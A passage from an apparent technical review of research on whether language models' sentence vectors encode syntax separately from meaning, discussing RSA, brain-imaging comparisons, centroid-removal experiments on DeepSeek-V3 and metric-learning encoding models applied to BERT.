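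The sentences differed in up to three ways: whether they were active or passive, whether they used "to", and whether they were clefts such as "It was the man who…". In all four models, similarity fell as the number of differences rose from one to three, whether or not the roles matched. The nouns and the verb were constant, so they can't explain this. But each of the three changes also adds function words, which may account for some or all of the effect.

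### Swapped roles in the brain

In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) used sentences with swapped roles to compare language models with the human brain. They wrote 108 sentences in six blocks of 18, each beginning with a sentence such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added details such as a place or time, which changes the words more than the event. Others replaced the subject, verb or object. In the swapped variants, the same people and things took different roles, so the director might bring the cameraman to the equipment.

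Thirty people read every sentence four times in a 7-tesla MRI scanner. Fodor and colleagues computed how similar brain activity was for each pair of sentences, then correlated these similarities with those that several representations gave for the same pairs. They used Spearman's partial correlation to remove the effect of differences in sentence length.

Across all 5,778 pairs, every representation correlated positively with activity in the brain's language areas, and transformers did no better than averaged word vectors. Most of these pairs come from different blocks and share few words, so vocabulary is enough to tell them apart. The 918 pairs within blocks are a harder test, and the table shows how the representations correlate on them with brain activity and with similarity ratings from a separate group of about 500 people.

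| Representation | Correlation with the brain | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Meaning graphs | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The meaning graphs link each event to its participants. For the hybrid, GPT-4 assigned the parts of each sentence to eight roles, such as agent, patient and location. Fodor and colleagues then averaged fixed word vectors within each role and compared sentences role by role.

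Averaged word vectors scored negatively partly because of the choice of sentences. Within a block, swapped sentences share nearly all their words but describe different events, while sentences with added details share fewer words but describe nearly the same event. Word similarity therefore tends to be high where similarity of meaning is low, so brain activity that followed meaning would correlate negatively with word similarity. The transformers scored between the averaged word vectors and the two representations with explicit roles.

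In this study, "sentence structure" mostly means roles, which a syntactic matrix would not have captured. At a reviewer's request, Fodor and colleagues added comparisons of constituency trees by edit distance and by shared subtrees. These comparisons had low correlations with the brain, apparently because swapped sentences have almost the same tree as the originals.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the brain scores. Within blocks, the human similarity ratings barely correlated with brain activity, although the raters agreed closely with one another. Fodor and colleagues suggest that this is partly because raters compared sentences directly, while people in the scanner read them one at a time. Still, if people's judgements of meaning don't match the brain data, a model's failure to match it is hard to interpret. The sign of a small correlation can also change with the distance measure,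 as it did for the meaning graphs.

A reviewer of the first version of *When word order matters* objected that a low correlation does not show that transformers fail to encode syntax. They may encode it in a form that RSA doesn't detect, or their distances may reflect many other aspects of meaning. The reviewer added that a high correlation can arise for reasons unrelated to syntax, such as sentence length, spelling or shared words.

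Fodor and colleagues agreed with the first point. They replied that they claim only that distances between transformer vectors differ from distances between brain patterns, and that models with explicit roles fit the brain better on these sentences. Their data show that a transformer can evidently work out who did what to whom, even if distances between sentence vectors reflect it only weakly. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of each pair, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with the human ones within blocks, higher than any other method. The hybrid also depends on GPT-4 to identify the roles.

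On the second point, they answered that they had controlled for length and built the blocks to keep words similar. But they accepted that most of their pairs differ in more than one way, so the control for words is only approximate.

### Agreement between models

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, replaced the syntactic matrix with the distances from a second model. They used RSA to measure how much 16 models, from small versions of BERT to 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Mistral, agree on which sentences are close together. Wu and Khosla varied the sentences because agreement alone doesn't show what the models have in common.

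One experiment held syntactic form constant. Another language model wrote 150 groups of 50 sentences, and the sentences in each group had the same clause type, phrase structure and word order but different content words. Average agreement was 0.33 within these groups, 0.48 across the varied anchor sentences from which the groups were made, and 0.50 within groups that kept the meaning constant but varied the wording and form.

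Agreement fell when the sentences no longer differed in form, which suggests that the models respond to form in partly similar ways. The drop may not be due to syntax alone, since sentences with the same form also tend to have similar lengths and function words. The 0.48 figure is an average over the anchors of five kinds of group, so it is only a rough baseline for the syntactic ones.

In other experiments, Wu and Khosla gave one model the original sentences and the other model altered versions. For each pair of sentences i and j, they measured the first model's distance between i and j and the second model's distance between i and the altered j. They then correlated the two sets of distances. If the alteration doesn't change the second model's distances, the correlation stays the same.

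| Alteration | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Scrambled words | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Content words only, in random order | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Scrambling keeps every word, so the fall in agreement to 0.22 shows that the models agree on more than vocabulary, but not that they agree on syntax. The paraphrases also varied in syntax, and they lowered agreement by only 0.03. Agreement seems to depend on the sentences having some coherent structure and meaning, and much less on which structure they have. Scrambled text is also unlike most of what the models saw in training, and the second model may handle it erratically.

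Swapping subjects and objects, as in "The doctor advised the president", barely reduced agreement. A change that Wu and Khosla call hierarchical syntax also had little effect. It turned "The journalist investigated which athlete the team had recruited" into "The journalist investigated which team the athlete had joined", which moves the nouns and changes the verb but keeps the same delexicalised tree. The result is therefore further evidence, in line with Denning and colleagues, that roles have little effect on the distances between sentences, but it does not show how much a change in the tree would matter.

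### Sentences made of nonsense

Nonsense words let a researcher keep a sentence's structure while removing most of its meaning. Linguists call such sentences jabberwocky, after Lewis Carroll's poem. Wu and Khosla took 750 natural sentences and replaced the content words with invented words of similar length and spelling, leaving function words and word order unchanged. They also made randomly ordered lists of the real content words and of the invented ones. This time both models read the same version.

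| | Real words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| In sentences | Above 0.48 | 0.34 |
| In random lists | 0.38 | 0.31 |

Agreement was highest when Wu and Khosla replaced no words, and it was still about 0.48 after they replaced one noun, verb or adjective.

The models agreed at 0.31 even on lists of invented words, which have neither structure nor meaning, perhaps because of length and spelling. Compared with those lists, structure alone added 0.03 and real words alone added 0.07. Natural sentences scored higher than the total of about 0.41, so structure and meaning have an additional effect when combined. Function words, which the lists left out, may account for part of the 0.03. On a second set of sentences, written by people for a brain study, the three artificial conditions differed less.

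Li and colleagues instead made nonsense sentences from real words, to avoid giving the model tokens that weren't in its training data. They put random nouns, verbs and adjectives into templates, which produced sentences such as "She traded her the epicenter". Then they measured the distance between RoBERTa's vector for the verb in each sentence and its average vectors for verbs that typify each construction, such as "gave" for the ditransitive. The random verb was closer to the typical verb of its own construction than to those of the other constructions. The verb itself can't explain this result, because any verb could appear in any template.

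Other words in the sentence might explain the result. Li and colleagues note that "from" occurs only in the template for removal ("He declined it from her") and "on" only in the one for caused motion. They think this explanation is unlikely, because the ditransitive and resultative templates have no such word and gave the same result. But those templates also differ in their function words. Only the ditransitive has "him" or "her" directly after the verb, followed by "the", and only the resultative has no function word after "it". The verb's vector could reflect these neighbours without representing the construction as a whole.

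### What templates cost

Function words are the hardest to control because they are usually part of the structure. In the table of actives, passives and clefts, two sentences have the same function words exactly when they are in the same column. A matrix for function words would therefore be identical to the syntactic matrix, and r_sw would be 1. The denominator of the partial correlation would then be 0, so no calculation could separate the two hypotheses.

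The solution is to find different structures that use the same words. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, have a suitable pair:

- The politicians advised the potters that were waiting.
- The potters that the politicians advised were waiting.

They also compared pairs of sentences that differ only in "and" or "that", such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" and "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting". In six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they tested whether sentences that were close neighbours in one structure had partners that were close neighbours in the other. For both contrasts, the neighbours were almost the same.

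The models may still have registered the difference in structure. Each set contained sentences of only one type, so a sentence's neighbours depended mainly on its words. If a model moved every sentence with "that" by the same amount in the same direction, the neighbours would not change. Such a shift would show up in a single dissimilarity matrix containing both structures.

Sentences about babbling blacksmiths are also unlike most text, and Baroni and colleagues call for tests on more natural data. Results from odd sentences may not carry over, because Wu and Khosla found that models agreed less as sentences became less natural. Fodor and colleagues wrote plausible sentences, but used only single active clauses without pronouns or names. Having another language model write the sentences gives more variety but introduces errors that are hard to find. Wu and Khosla's procedure discarded more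 than 16,000 sentences while building the groups with a constant syntactic form, far more than for any other kind of group. The final check by hand covered ten randomly chosen examples of each kind.

Templates also produce many sentence pairs from few structures. Combining ten structures with ten word sets gives 100 sentences, and so 4,950 sentence pairs, but only 45 pairs of different structures. Adding word sets makes the estimate for those ten structures more precise, but provides no evidence about other structures. Fodor and colleagues dropped a plan to resample their sentences when calculating margins of error, because they had constructed the sentences rather than drawn them at random. Their margins therefore indicate how far the results would hold for other readers, but not for other sentences.

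Repetition also causes problems in experiments with people. Fodor and colleagues suspect that seeing so many similar pairs changed how their raters judged similarity. Denning and colleagues reduced that risk by showing each person very few of the test pairs. Repetition across sentences can't affect a language model that processes each sentence separately, but the small vocabulary still limits how far the results generalize. If a template has only ten verbs, any peculiarity in how the model represents one of them affects a tenth of the sentences.

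## Can syntax be separated from meaning in a model's geometry?

Templates control which words occur with which structures in the sentences a model reads, but they don't show whether the model keeps syntax and meaning apart in its vectors. If it does, a researcher should be able to remove the syntactic part of a sentence vector and keep the meaning, or do the reverse. Acevedo and colleagues tried both with DeepSeek-V3, in a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They concluded that syntax and meaning are partly separable, and that syntax is easier to isolate. Their evidence for some separation is fairly good, but their evidence that syntax is easier to isolate is weak.

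### Sentences matched by structure or by meaning

The language model Gemini generated templates, which are sequences of six to ten parts of speech, and then wrote sentences to fit them. After dropping templates with fewer than five sentences, Acevedo and colleagues had 2,098 original sentences in 96 templates, about 22 per template. Gemini or ChatGPT then wrote a "syntax twin" for each original, which fits the same template but has an unrelated meaning. The twin of "They were constantly monitored within the system" is "He was kindly remembered throughout the town". An original and its twin share about a tenth of their words on average.

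To match sentences by meaning, Acevedo and colleagues had language models write an English paraphrase of each original and translate it into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. The paraphrases were meant to change the structure, so "We must carefully observe the rules" became "The rules must be followed with care". They dropped paraphrases whose word overlap with the original was 0.65 or more. Each meaning occurs with only one or two English structures, so the design is not crossed.

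### A score based on nearest neighbours

The score compares the arrangement of the original sentences with that of their twins. Suppose that, among the originals, the nearest neighbour of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is sentence 57. The researcher then ranks the other twins by their distance from the traveller sentence's twin, "A clever fox hid behind a bush". If eleven of them are closer than twin 57, the rank is 12.

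Write A for the arrangement of the originals, B for that of the twins and N for the number of pairs. Let a(i) be the nearest neighbour of sentence i in A, and let r_B(i, j) be the rank of j among the neighbours of i in B. Then

   Δ(A→B) = (2 / N²) · Σ r_B(i, a(i))

with the sum running over all N sentences. This is the Information Imbalance, which Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, introduced for choosing among descriptions of the same data. It is close to 0 if neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, and close to 1 if the two arrangements are unrelated. It can differ between the two directions. For example, knowing a number determines its square, but knowing the square leaves the sign open. Acevedo and colleagues average the two directions, which discards this difference:

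   similarity = 1 − [Δ(A→B) + Δ(B→A)] / 2

With 2,000 pairs, a similarity of 0.7 means that a sentence's nearest neighbour in one set is, on average, about the 300th nearest in the other. By chance, it would be around the 1,000th. A model that grouped sentences perfectly by template but ordered them randomly within each one would score about 0.99. Because the score is an average, 0.7 could mean either that all the neighbours match moderately or that 70% match almost perfectly and the other 30% are random.

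RSA would use the same two dissimilarity matrices but correlate all of their roughly two million distances. The neighbour score takes only the smallest distance in each row and looks up the rank of the same pair in the other matrix. If a model puts each template's sentences in a tight cluster but arranges the clusters differently for the originals and the twins, the neighbour score would be high, because each sentence is still surrounded by others from its template. The RSA correlation could be close to zero, because most pairs of sentences come from different clusters.

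This happens with real models too. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compared image models with text models and corrected the scores for chance agreement. The models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but agreement on measures of the overall geometry largely disappeared. A high neighbour score for syntax therefore doesn't guarantee a high correlation with a syntactic matrix.

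Acevedo and colleagues chose neighbour-based measures because earlier work had found problems with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which, like RSA, measures overall geometry. Those problems do not necessarily affect RSA. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) compared random vectors of 100,000 numbers with shortened copies of those vectors. CKA was close to 1 even when the copies kept only a small fraction of the numbers, whereas RSA and the neighbour-based measures still varied with how much was missing.

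### Averaging sentences to isolate their syntax

A syntactic centroid is the average of a model's vectors for sentences that have the same structure but different meanings. Averaging should preserve anything the vectors have in common, while the parts that depend on meaning should largely cancel out.

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, had already used such averages with GPT-2. For each sentence in a set of spoken stories, they generated ten others by substituting words with the same part of speech and grammatical relation, then corrected the grammar automatically. They compared path lengths between words in the dependency trees and kept the sentences whose trees best matched the original's. In their example, "not very happy" becomes phrases such as "dimly so true". The averages changed little once they included about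 eight sentences.

Caucheteux and colleagues also tested what a linear decoder could recover from the averages. It could recover a word's part of speech and the depth of the tree, but not the word's frequency, semantic category or fixed word vector, all of which could be recovered from GPT-2's ordinary activations. The researchers then used the averages to predict brain activity in 345 people listening to the stories, and found that syntax and meaning involved overlapping regions spread widely across the brain.

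One group defined meaning as whatever remained after accounting for syntax, which they acknowledged would include style and emotional tone. Acevedo and colleagues instead built a semantic centroid by averaging the model's representations of a sentence's six translations. Because the languages differ in vocabulary and word order, what the translations share should be mostly meaning.

To remove a centroid, they use a projection. If X is the sentence vector and S the centroid, the new vector is

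   X − [(X · S) / |S|²] · S

For example, let X be (3, 4) and S be (2, 0). The dot product is 6 and |S|² is 4, so the formula subtracts 1.5 times S, which is (3, 0). This leaves (0, 4), which has no component in the direction of S. Using (10, 0) as the centroid would give the same result, because only the direction matters. The removed part accounts for 9 of the original squared length of 25, or 36%.

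Simply subtracting S would be riskier, because if two sentences both contained little of S, subtracting it would give them the same new component and make them look more alike. Acevedo and colleagues observed this effect when they subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation from English paraphrase pairs. They also computed the originals' centroids from the twins, and the twins' centroids from the originals, so that removing a centroid would not remove part of a neighbouring sentence.

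### Removing one component at a time

Before any centroid is removed, the similarity between originals and twins is above 0.7 at every layer with the last six tokens concatenated and above 0.4 with averaged tokens. Removing each sentence's syntactic centroid eliminates a large part of this similarity. Removing the centroid of a randomly chosen template usually has less effect, which suggests that the centroids carry information about particular templates. In the middle layers with concatenated tokens, however, removing a wrong centroid also lowers the similarity considerably. Acevedo and colleagues do not explain this, but the centroids there may all share a large common component, so that removing any of them removes much the same thing.

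Paraphrases, by contrast, have low similarity in the early layers and high similarity in the central ones. Their similarity is higher with averaged tokens than with concatenated ones. Removing the semantic centroid lowers this similarity sharply in the central layers, more than removing an unrelated sentence's centroid does. Using six languages rather than four makes no significant difference.

The main question is what happens when the researchers remove one kind of centroid and measure the other kind of similarity:

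| Centroid removed | Similarity measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Originals and syntax twins | Largely unchanged; an unrelated semantic centroid has a comparable effect |
| Syntactic | Originals and paraphrases | Clearly lower, especially in central layers; an unrelated syntactic centroid has less effect |

Acevedo and colleagues infer that syntax is approximately independent of meaning in the model, but that meaning depends partly on syntax. They suggest that removing syntax may also remove information that matters for meaning, such as a noun's position relative to the verb. Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, two much smaller models, gave similar results.

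In the central layers, the syntactic and semantic centroids together account for at most about 40% of each vector's squared length. The rest may include aspects of syntax and meaning that a single direction can't capture, and other kinds of information.

### Results from two probes

Acevedo and colleagues also tested how each removal affects two tasks. In one, a linear classifier identifies which of the 96 templates a sentence follows. In the other, a sentence's own paraphrase must be among the three paraphrases closest to the sentence. The table shows the best result from any layer of DeepSeek-V3.

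| Centroid removed | Template accuracy | Paraphrase recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Semantic | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntactic | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated semantic | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Unrelated syntactic | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Removing meaning makes paraphrases harder to find but leaves template accuracy largely intact. Removing syntax lowers template accuracy and makes paraphrases slightly easier to find. It also raised paraphrase recall in Qwen2-7b, from 0.91 to 0.92, and in Gemma3-12b, from 0.55 to 0.64. In both models, template accuracy fell to 0.01, which is what random guessing among 96 equally common templates would give.

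The rise in recall is hard to reconcile with the claimed asymmetry. If removing the syntactic centroid also removed part of the meaning, paraphrases should be harder to find. Sampling error probably doesn't explain DeepSeek-V3's gain of 0.05, since it would be only about 0.01 with roughly 1,600 sentences, and recall rose in all three models.

The gain is easy to explain. A paraphrase usually has a different structure from the original, so a sentence's syntax can draw it towards wrong paraphrases with a similar structure. Removing the syntax weakens these false matches. The fall in the neighbour score is harder to explain. Part of the answer may be that the table reports only the best layer for each condition. Recall could fall in the central layers, where the neighbour score falls most, and still reach a higher maximum in another layer.

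The drop in template accuracy to 0.10 also does not show that the syntax is gone. The researchers trained the classifier on intact vectors of the twins and tested it on altered vectors of the originals. The classifier scores every template, and each score probably depends heavily on the direction of that template's centroid. The alteration removes the direction of the correct template's centroid and leaves the evidence for the other 95 templates mostly in place. A classifier trained on altered vectors might still identify many templates.

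### Is the asymmetry in the model or in the test?

The two cross-tests differ in ways that could produce the asymmetry on their own. Syntax twins have unrelated meanings by design, so meaning can hardly explain why the arrangement of the twins resembles that of the originals, and removing it should have little effect. Acevedo and colleagues also translated only the originals, and they removed the original's semantic centroid from both sentences in a pair. For the twin, that centroid represents the meaning of an unrelated sentence, so the twin kept its own meaning. It is therefore unsurprising that the correct semantic centroid had about the same effect as a random one.

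Paraphrases, by contrast, can keep some of the original's structure. "The rules must be followed with care" is passive, but it still has "must", a verb, and a noun phrase made of "the" and a plural noun. If two originals contain "must", their paraphrases may well contain it too. Part of the similarity between originals and paraphrases could therefore have been syntactic, and removing syntax would lower that similarity without affecting meaning.

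The tests also treat the sentences differently. The researchers altered both members of each pair and concatenated tokens when removing meaning, but altered only the originals and averaged tokens when removing syntax. Changing only one arrangement can reduce its agreement with the other, whatever the change removes. Removing an unrelated syntactic centroid lowered the similarity less, but it also changes the vectors less, because a sentence's vector contains less of another template's centroid.

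The geometry doesn't obviously explain an asymmetry either. After the researchers subtracted the overall average vector, the syntactic and semantic centroids of a sentence had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.1. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if only the centroids mattered, removing either one would disturb the other slightly and by the same amount.

A fairer comparison would use twins with their own translations and alter both members of every pair in both tests. It would also need paraphrases structurally unrelated to the originals. These are much harder to write than twins with unrelated meanings.

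### Separate subspaces found by training

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) used a trained linear transformation instead of averaging sentences. It divides each sentence vector into three blocks of numbers, one for syntax, one for meaning and one for everything else. They trained it to place sentences with the same template close together in the syntax block, and paraphrases close together in the meaning block. The training set had 3,900 sentences, and the models were GPT-2 XL and two small versions of Pythia.

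The result was tested on 627 other sentences. The syntax test had one sentence with the same template hidden among 70 paraphrases, and the meaning test had one paraphrase hidden among 70 sentences with the same template. For one of the models, the table shows how often the wrong block found the hidden sentence as the nearest neighbour, as a percentage of the right block's successes.

| Transformation allowed | Meaning block on syntax | Syntax block on meaning |
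|---|---|---|
| Sorting individual neurons into blocks | 67% | 84% |
| Rotation | 15% | 33% |
| Any invertible linear transformation | 6% | 34% |

Individual neurons don't divide neatly into syntactic and semantic ones, but combinations of neurons separate much more cleanly. The meaning block retains very little of the ability to match structures. This agrees more closely with the probe results for DeepSeek-V3, in which removing syntax left paraphrase recall intact, than with the fall in the neighbour score.

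The syntax block still finds paraphrases about a third as often as the meaning block. Saha and colleagues point out that paraphrases often share many words, which would help any block that retained some vocabulary. The transformation is also trained, so the result, like a probe's, doesn't show that the separation is prominent in the distances between the original vectors.

Shared function words may also help the syntax block. One of Saha and colleagues' templates produced "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting", which both contain "through", "their" and "when". They report that sentences with the same template rarely have the same token in the same position. But they averaged over each sentence's tokens, so a shared word affects the sentence's vector wherever it appears.

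### What the twins share besides syntax

Function words are a problem for the neighbour score too. For example, the template of "They were constantly monitored within the system" has a determiner just before its last word, and in many sentences that determiner will be "the". With concatenated tokens, any two such sentences have nearly the same numbers in one section of their vectors, even before the model has combined any words. The same is true of their twins, so the two arrangements will resemble each other to some extent even if the model only looks up each word.

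Function words shared within each set can make the two arrangements similar, even though an original and its twin have few words in common. The score compares originals with originals and twins with twins, never an original with its twin, so this can happen even if no original shares any words with its twin.

Length and position may also contribute. A twin has the same number of words as its original, and concatenation lines up words that stand in the same place. The high similarity in DeepSeek-V3's first layers is consistent with such simple cues, since these layers have done little processing. Position matters for other methods too. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) examined how well structural probes recover different grammatical relations, and found that most of the variation could be predicted from how far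 apart the related words usually are in the sentence and how diverse the relation's heads are.

To check the similarity scores, Acevedo and colleagues paired sentences at random, which gave a score of 0 at every layer. But random pairing removes the match in length and function words as well as in syntax. Bag-of-words and untrained baselines, scored the same way, would show how much of the 0.7 score requires a trained model. Pairing each sentence with one that has the same length and function words but a different structure would also show this.

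Results from training are also ambiguous. In Pythia-6.9b, the syntactic centroids accounted for up to about half of the squared length very early in training, and the semantic centroids' share grew later. Models may learn syntax before meaning, or the syntactic centroids may reflect regularities in word position and frequency that a model learns before much grammar.

As with "She saw the man with the telescope", one sequence of parts of speech can also hide two structures. Acevedo and colleagues give this pair:

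```
I [ate [the mango] [with a spoon]]
I [liked [the twist [in the plot]]]
```

The prepositional phrase belongs to the verb phrase in the first sentence and to the noun phrase in the second. In a constituency tree, the difference can be as small as one extra noun-phrase node, which is a tree edit distance of 1. The researchers checked examples of every template by hand and found that each template tended to have a single structure. This makes the centroids less likely to mix structures, but the data can't be used to test whether the model distinguishes those structures. A model that recorded only the sequence of parts of speech could do just as well.

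The templates also separate sentences that most linguists would say have the same structure. The tags distinguish singular from plural nouns and past-tense from present-tense verbs, so "The dog chased the cat" and "The dogs chased the cats" belong to different templates. A centroid may therefore partly represent number and tense, which affect meaning as well as grammar.

A direct test would collect many sentences with the same sequence of part-of-speech tags, divide them by what the prepositional phrase attaches to, and compare distances within and between the two groups. The nouns and verbs would need to be varied carefully because their meanings can hint at the attachment, since spoons are typical instruments and plots typically contain twists. Longer sentences would also help, because ten words leave little room for clauses within clauses, where a tree differs most from a list of parts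 of speech. But it would be harder to write pairs of longer sentences with exactly the same tags, and the last six tokens would cover less of each sentence.

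## Which grammatical properties account for the distances?

A syntactic matrix combines many grammatical properties into one distance for each pair of sentences. Two sentences can be far apart because only one is a question, only one has a relative clause or, if the labels record grammatical number, only one has plural nouns. If the matrix has a correlation of 0.3 with a model's distances, any of these properties could be responsible. The templates for DeepSeek-V3 have the same drawback, since they mix phrase structure with number and tense.

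Giving each property its own matrix and correlating them one by one doesn't solve the problem. A matrix for tense could correlate with the model's distances because tense matters, or because the past-tense sentences happen to be longer and length matters. A researcher needs to fit all the properties together and see what each one adds. Metric-learning encoding models (MLEMs) do this. Jalouzot and colleagues introduced them in their 2024 study of BERT, and Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues refined them in the 2026 version of *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*

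### A weighted distance over features

Each feature gets its own dissimilarity matrix. For a feature with categories, such as tense, the entry is 0 if two sentences match and 1 if they don't. For a feature with a scale, such as how common a word is, the entry is the absolute difference between the two values. Write d for the list of a pair's entries, one per feature. The predicted distance between the two sentences is

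   D̂ = √(dᵀWd)

where W is a symmetric table of weights with one row and one column per feature. If tense (t) and subject number (n) are the only features, this works out to

   D̂ = √(w_t·d_t² + w_n·d_n² + 2·w_tn·d_t·d_n)

The weights w_t and w_n, on the diagonal of W, set the distance between two sentences that differ only in tense or only in number. The interaction weight w_tn adds or removes distance only when the sentences differ in both. W must be positive definite, meaning that dᵀWd is above zero for every d except the zero vector. Otherwise the formula could require the square root of a negative number.

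In the 2026 version, a program searches for the weights W that give the highest Spearman correlation between the predicted distances and the Euclidean distances between the model's sentence vectors. Ranks change in jumps as the weights change, which makes gradual improvement difficult, so the program uses a smooth approximation to the ranks.

Like a probe, an MLEM has trained weights. A probe uses them to reweight the model's vectors, whereas an MLEM reweights only the hypothesis and leaves the model's distances unchanged. With 12 features, W contains only 78 different weights, compared with 40,000 in Chrupała and Alishahi's regression on anchor sentences.

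### Two features worked through

Take four sentences that combine two tenses with two numbers:

- A: The dog barks.
- B: The dogs bark.
- C: The dog barked.
- D: The dogs barked.

Suppose a layer gives the model distances below. The last column shows the predictions for w_t = 16, w_n = 9 and no interaction.

| Pair | Tense differs | Number differs | Model distance | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
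| A–B | 0 | 1 | 3.1 | √9 = 3 |
| C–D | 0 | 1 | 2.9 | √9 = 3 |
| A–C | 1 | 0 | 3.8 | √16 = 4 |
| B–D | 1 | 0 | 4.2 | √16 = 4 |
| A–D | 1 | 1 | 5.3 | √(16 + 9) = 5 |
| B–C | 1 | 1 | 4.7 | √(16 + 9) = 5 |

The Spearman correlation between the last two columns is 0.96. It falls to 0.83 if tense and number both have a weight of 1, and to 0.48 if tense has a weight of 9 and number a weight of 16. The fit is therefore better when tense has a larger weight than number.

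It doesn't determine how much larger. Weights of 2 and 1 would put the pairs in the same order as 16 and 9, so the correlation would again be 0.96. More features and more sentences narrow the range of weights that fit equally well, but multiplying W by a positive number never changes the ranks.

With these two diagonal weights, positive definiteness requires w_tn to lie between −12 and 12. At those limits, the predicted distance for a pair that differs in both features would be √(25 − 24) = 1 or √(25 + 24) = 7. Two sentences that differ in both features can therefore be closer together than two that differ in only one, or almost as far apart as the sum of the two single-feature distances.

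The constraint guarantees a true distance only when there are no interactions, although Jalouzot and colleagues present the guarantee as holding with them too. If w_tn = −11, for example, "The dogs barked" is √3 ≈ 1.7 from both "The dog barks" and "The dog will bark". Those last two sentences differ only in tense, yet they are 4 apart, which is more than the sum of the other two distances (2√3 ≈ 3.5). This violates the triangle inequality, which distances between vectors always satisfy. A fitted W with strong interactions may therefore describe an arrangement that no set of vectors could have.

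### How much each feature matters

Since different weights can fit equally well, Jalouzot and colleagues measure a feature's importance by keeping the fitted W, randomly shuffling the feature's entries and recording how far the correlation falls. The drop is large if the predictions depended heavily on the feature.

In the four-sentence example, shuffling one feature's labels can divide the sentences into two pairs in three equally likely ways, including the original. The table shows the Spearman correlation for each.

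| Division after shuffling | Tense shuffled | Number shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, C and D | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| A and C, B and D | 0 | 0.96 |
| A and D, B and C | −0.96 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0 | 0.75 |
| Importance (0.96 minus the average) | 0.96 | 0.20 |

Tense is much more important than number in this layer. The two importances add up to 1.16, which is more than the original correlation, so they are not shares of a total. But they would be the same for weights of 2 and 1, so they are more informative than the weights.

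The example fits and tests W on the same sentences, so W could score well just because it suits that sample. To avoid this, the researchers use cross-validation. They divide the sentences into five parts, fit W on four and measure importance on the fifth, then repeat until they have tested on each part.

### Why the sentences have to be balanced

If every past-tense sentence in a collection had a plural subject and every present-tense sentence had a singular one, the dissimilarity matrices for tense and number would be identical, and neither an MLEM nor a partial correlation could separate their effects. If the two features were only correlated, the fit could still divide their joint effect between them almost arbitrarily.

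How important a property looks also depends on how common each of its values is. If 95% of subjects were singular, fewer than 10% of sentence pairs would differ in number. Shuffling would then affect few entries, so number would tend to look unimportant even if the model represented it clearly.

Ordinary text has both problems, so Jalouzot and colleagues generate their sentences from small grammars that combine the features evenly. In the 2026 study's set of relative-clause sentences, the dissimilarity matrices of the 12 features are almost uncorrelated. The four sentences about dogs are less well balanced. Their feature matrices have a correlation of −0.5, as in any crossed design of that size.

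### Grammatical features in BERT

The BERT study used four generated sets:

| Set | Sentences | Features | Typical contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences | 522 | 9 | "He smiles" and "He smiled" |
| Relative clauses | 7,680 | 14 | A clause attached to the subject or to the object |
| Long-range agreement | 7,680 | 14 | "The woman near the princesses sees the actress" and the same sentence with "princess" |
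| Large | 3,120 | 25 | All of these, plus sentences such as "Everyone sees himself" |

Only the large set had strong correlations between features. W was diagonal in this study, which rules out interactions and makes the squared distance a weighted sum. Jalouzot and colleagues fitted it with a regression that allowed no negative weights, and measured importance with a stricter form of shuffling designed for correlated features.

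For the short sentences, four features stood out, in this order:

1. **Clause type**, as in "He smiles" and "Who smiles?", was the most important feature in every layer.
2. **Subject type**, as in "He smiles" and "The boy smiles", came second.
3. **Tense** came third. Its importance grew in the middle layers and peaked at layer 5.
4. **Subject person**, as in "He smiles" and "I smile", was statistically significant only from layer 7 onwards.

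The order was the same in 25 other copies of BERT, each trained from different random starting weights. In an untrained BERT, each property's importance hardly changed from layer to layer, so the changes for tense and person must come from training.

The top two features may rank high partly because of simple cues. Questions in this set differ from statements in having a question mark and a "who" or "which", and "the boy" makes a sentence one word longer than "he" does. An MLEM can't separate the effect of clause type from the effect of a question mark if the two always occur together.

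The relative-clause sentences avoid this difficulty. Each combines one of two attachment sites with one of two clause types, as in these examples from the 2026 version:

| | Subject relative | Object relative |
|---|---|---|
| Attached to the subject | The woman who sees the girl likes the queen | The woman who the girl sees likes the queen |
| Attached to the object | The woman sees the girl who likes the queen | The woman likes the girl who the queen sees |

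All four structures have nine words and can be filled with the same words, so neither length nor a bag of words distinguishes them. The contrast therefore avoids the problems that function words and length caused in most of the earlier templates.

Subject number was important in every layer of BERT. Attachment site had almost no importance in the early layers, but its importance rose about a thousandfold at layer 5. Attachment site coincides exactly with the position of "who", which is the third word in one row of the table and the sixth in the other. But BERT receives the position of every word at its input, so if position alone were responsible, one might expect attachment site to matter in the early layers too. The late rise is therefore moderately good evidence that BERT computes something about the clause, though later layers could also respond more strongly to position.

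### Clusters within clusters

Jalouzot and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to plot the sentence vectors on a plane, keeping the distances between them as close as possible to the originals. At layer 7, the relative-clause sentences formed two large clusters, one for each subject number. Each contained two smaller clusters, one for each attachment site, and these were divided again by verb. At layer 11, the short sentences formed similarly nested clusters by clause type, subject type and tense.

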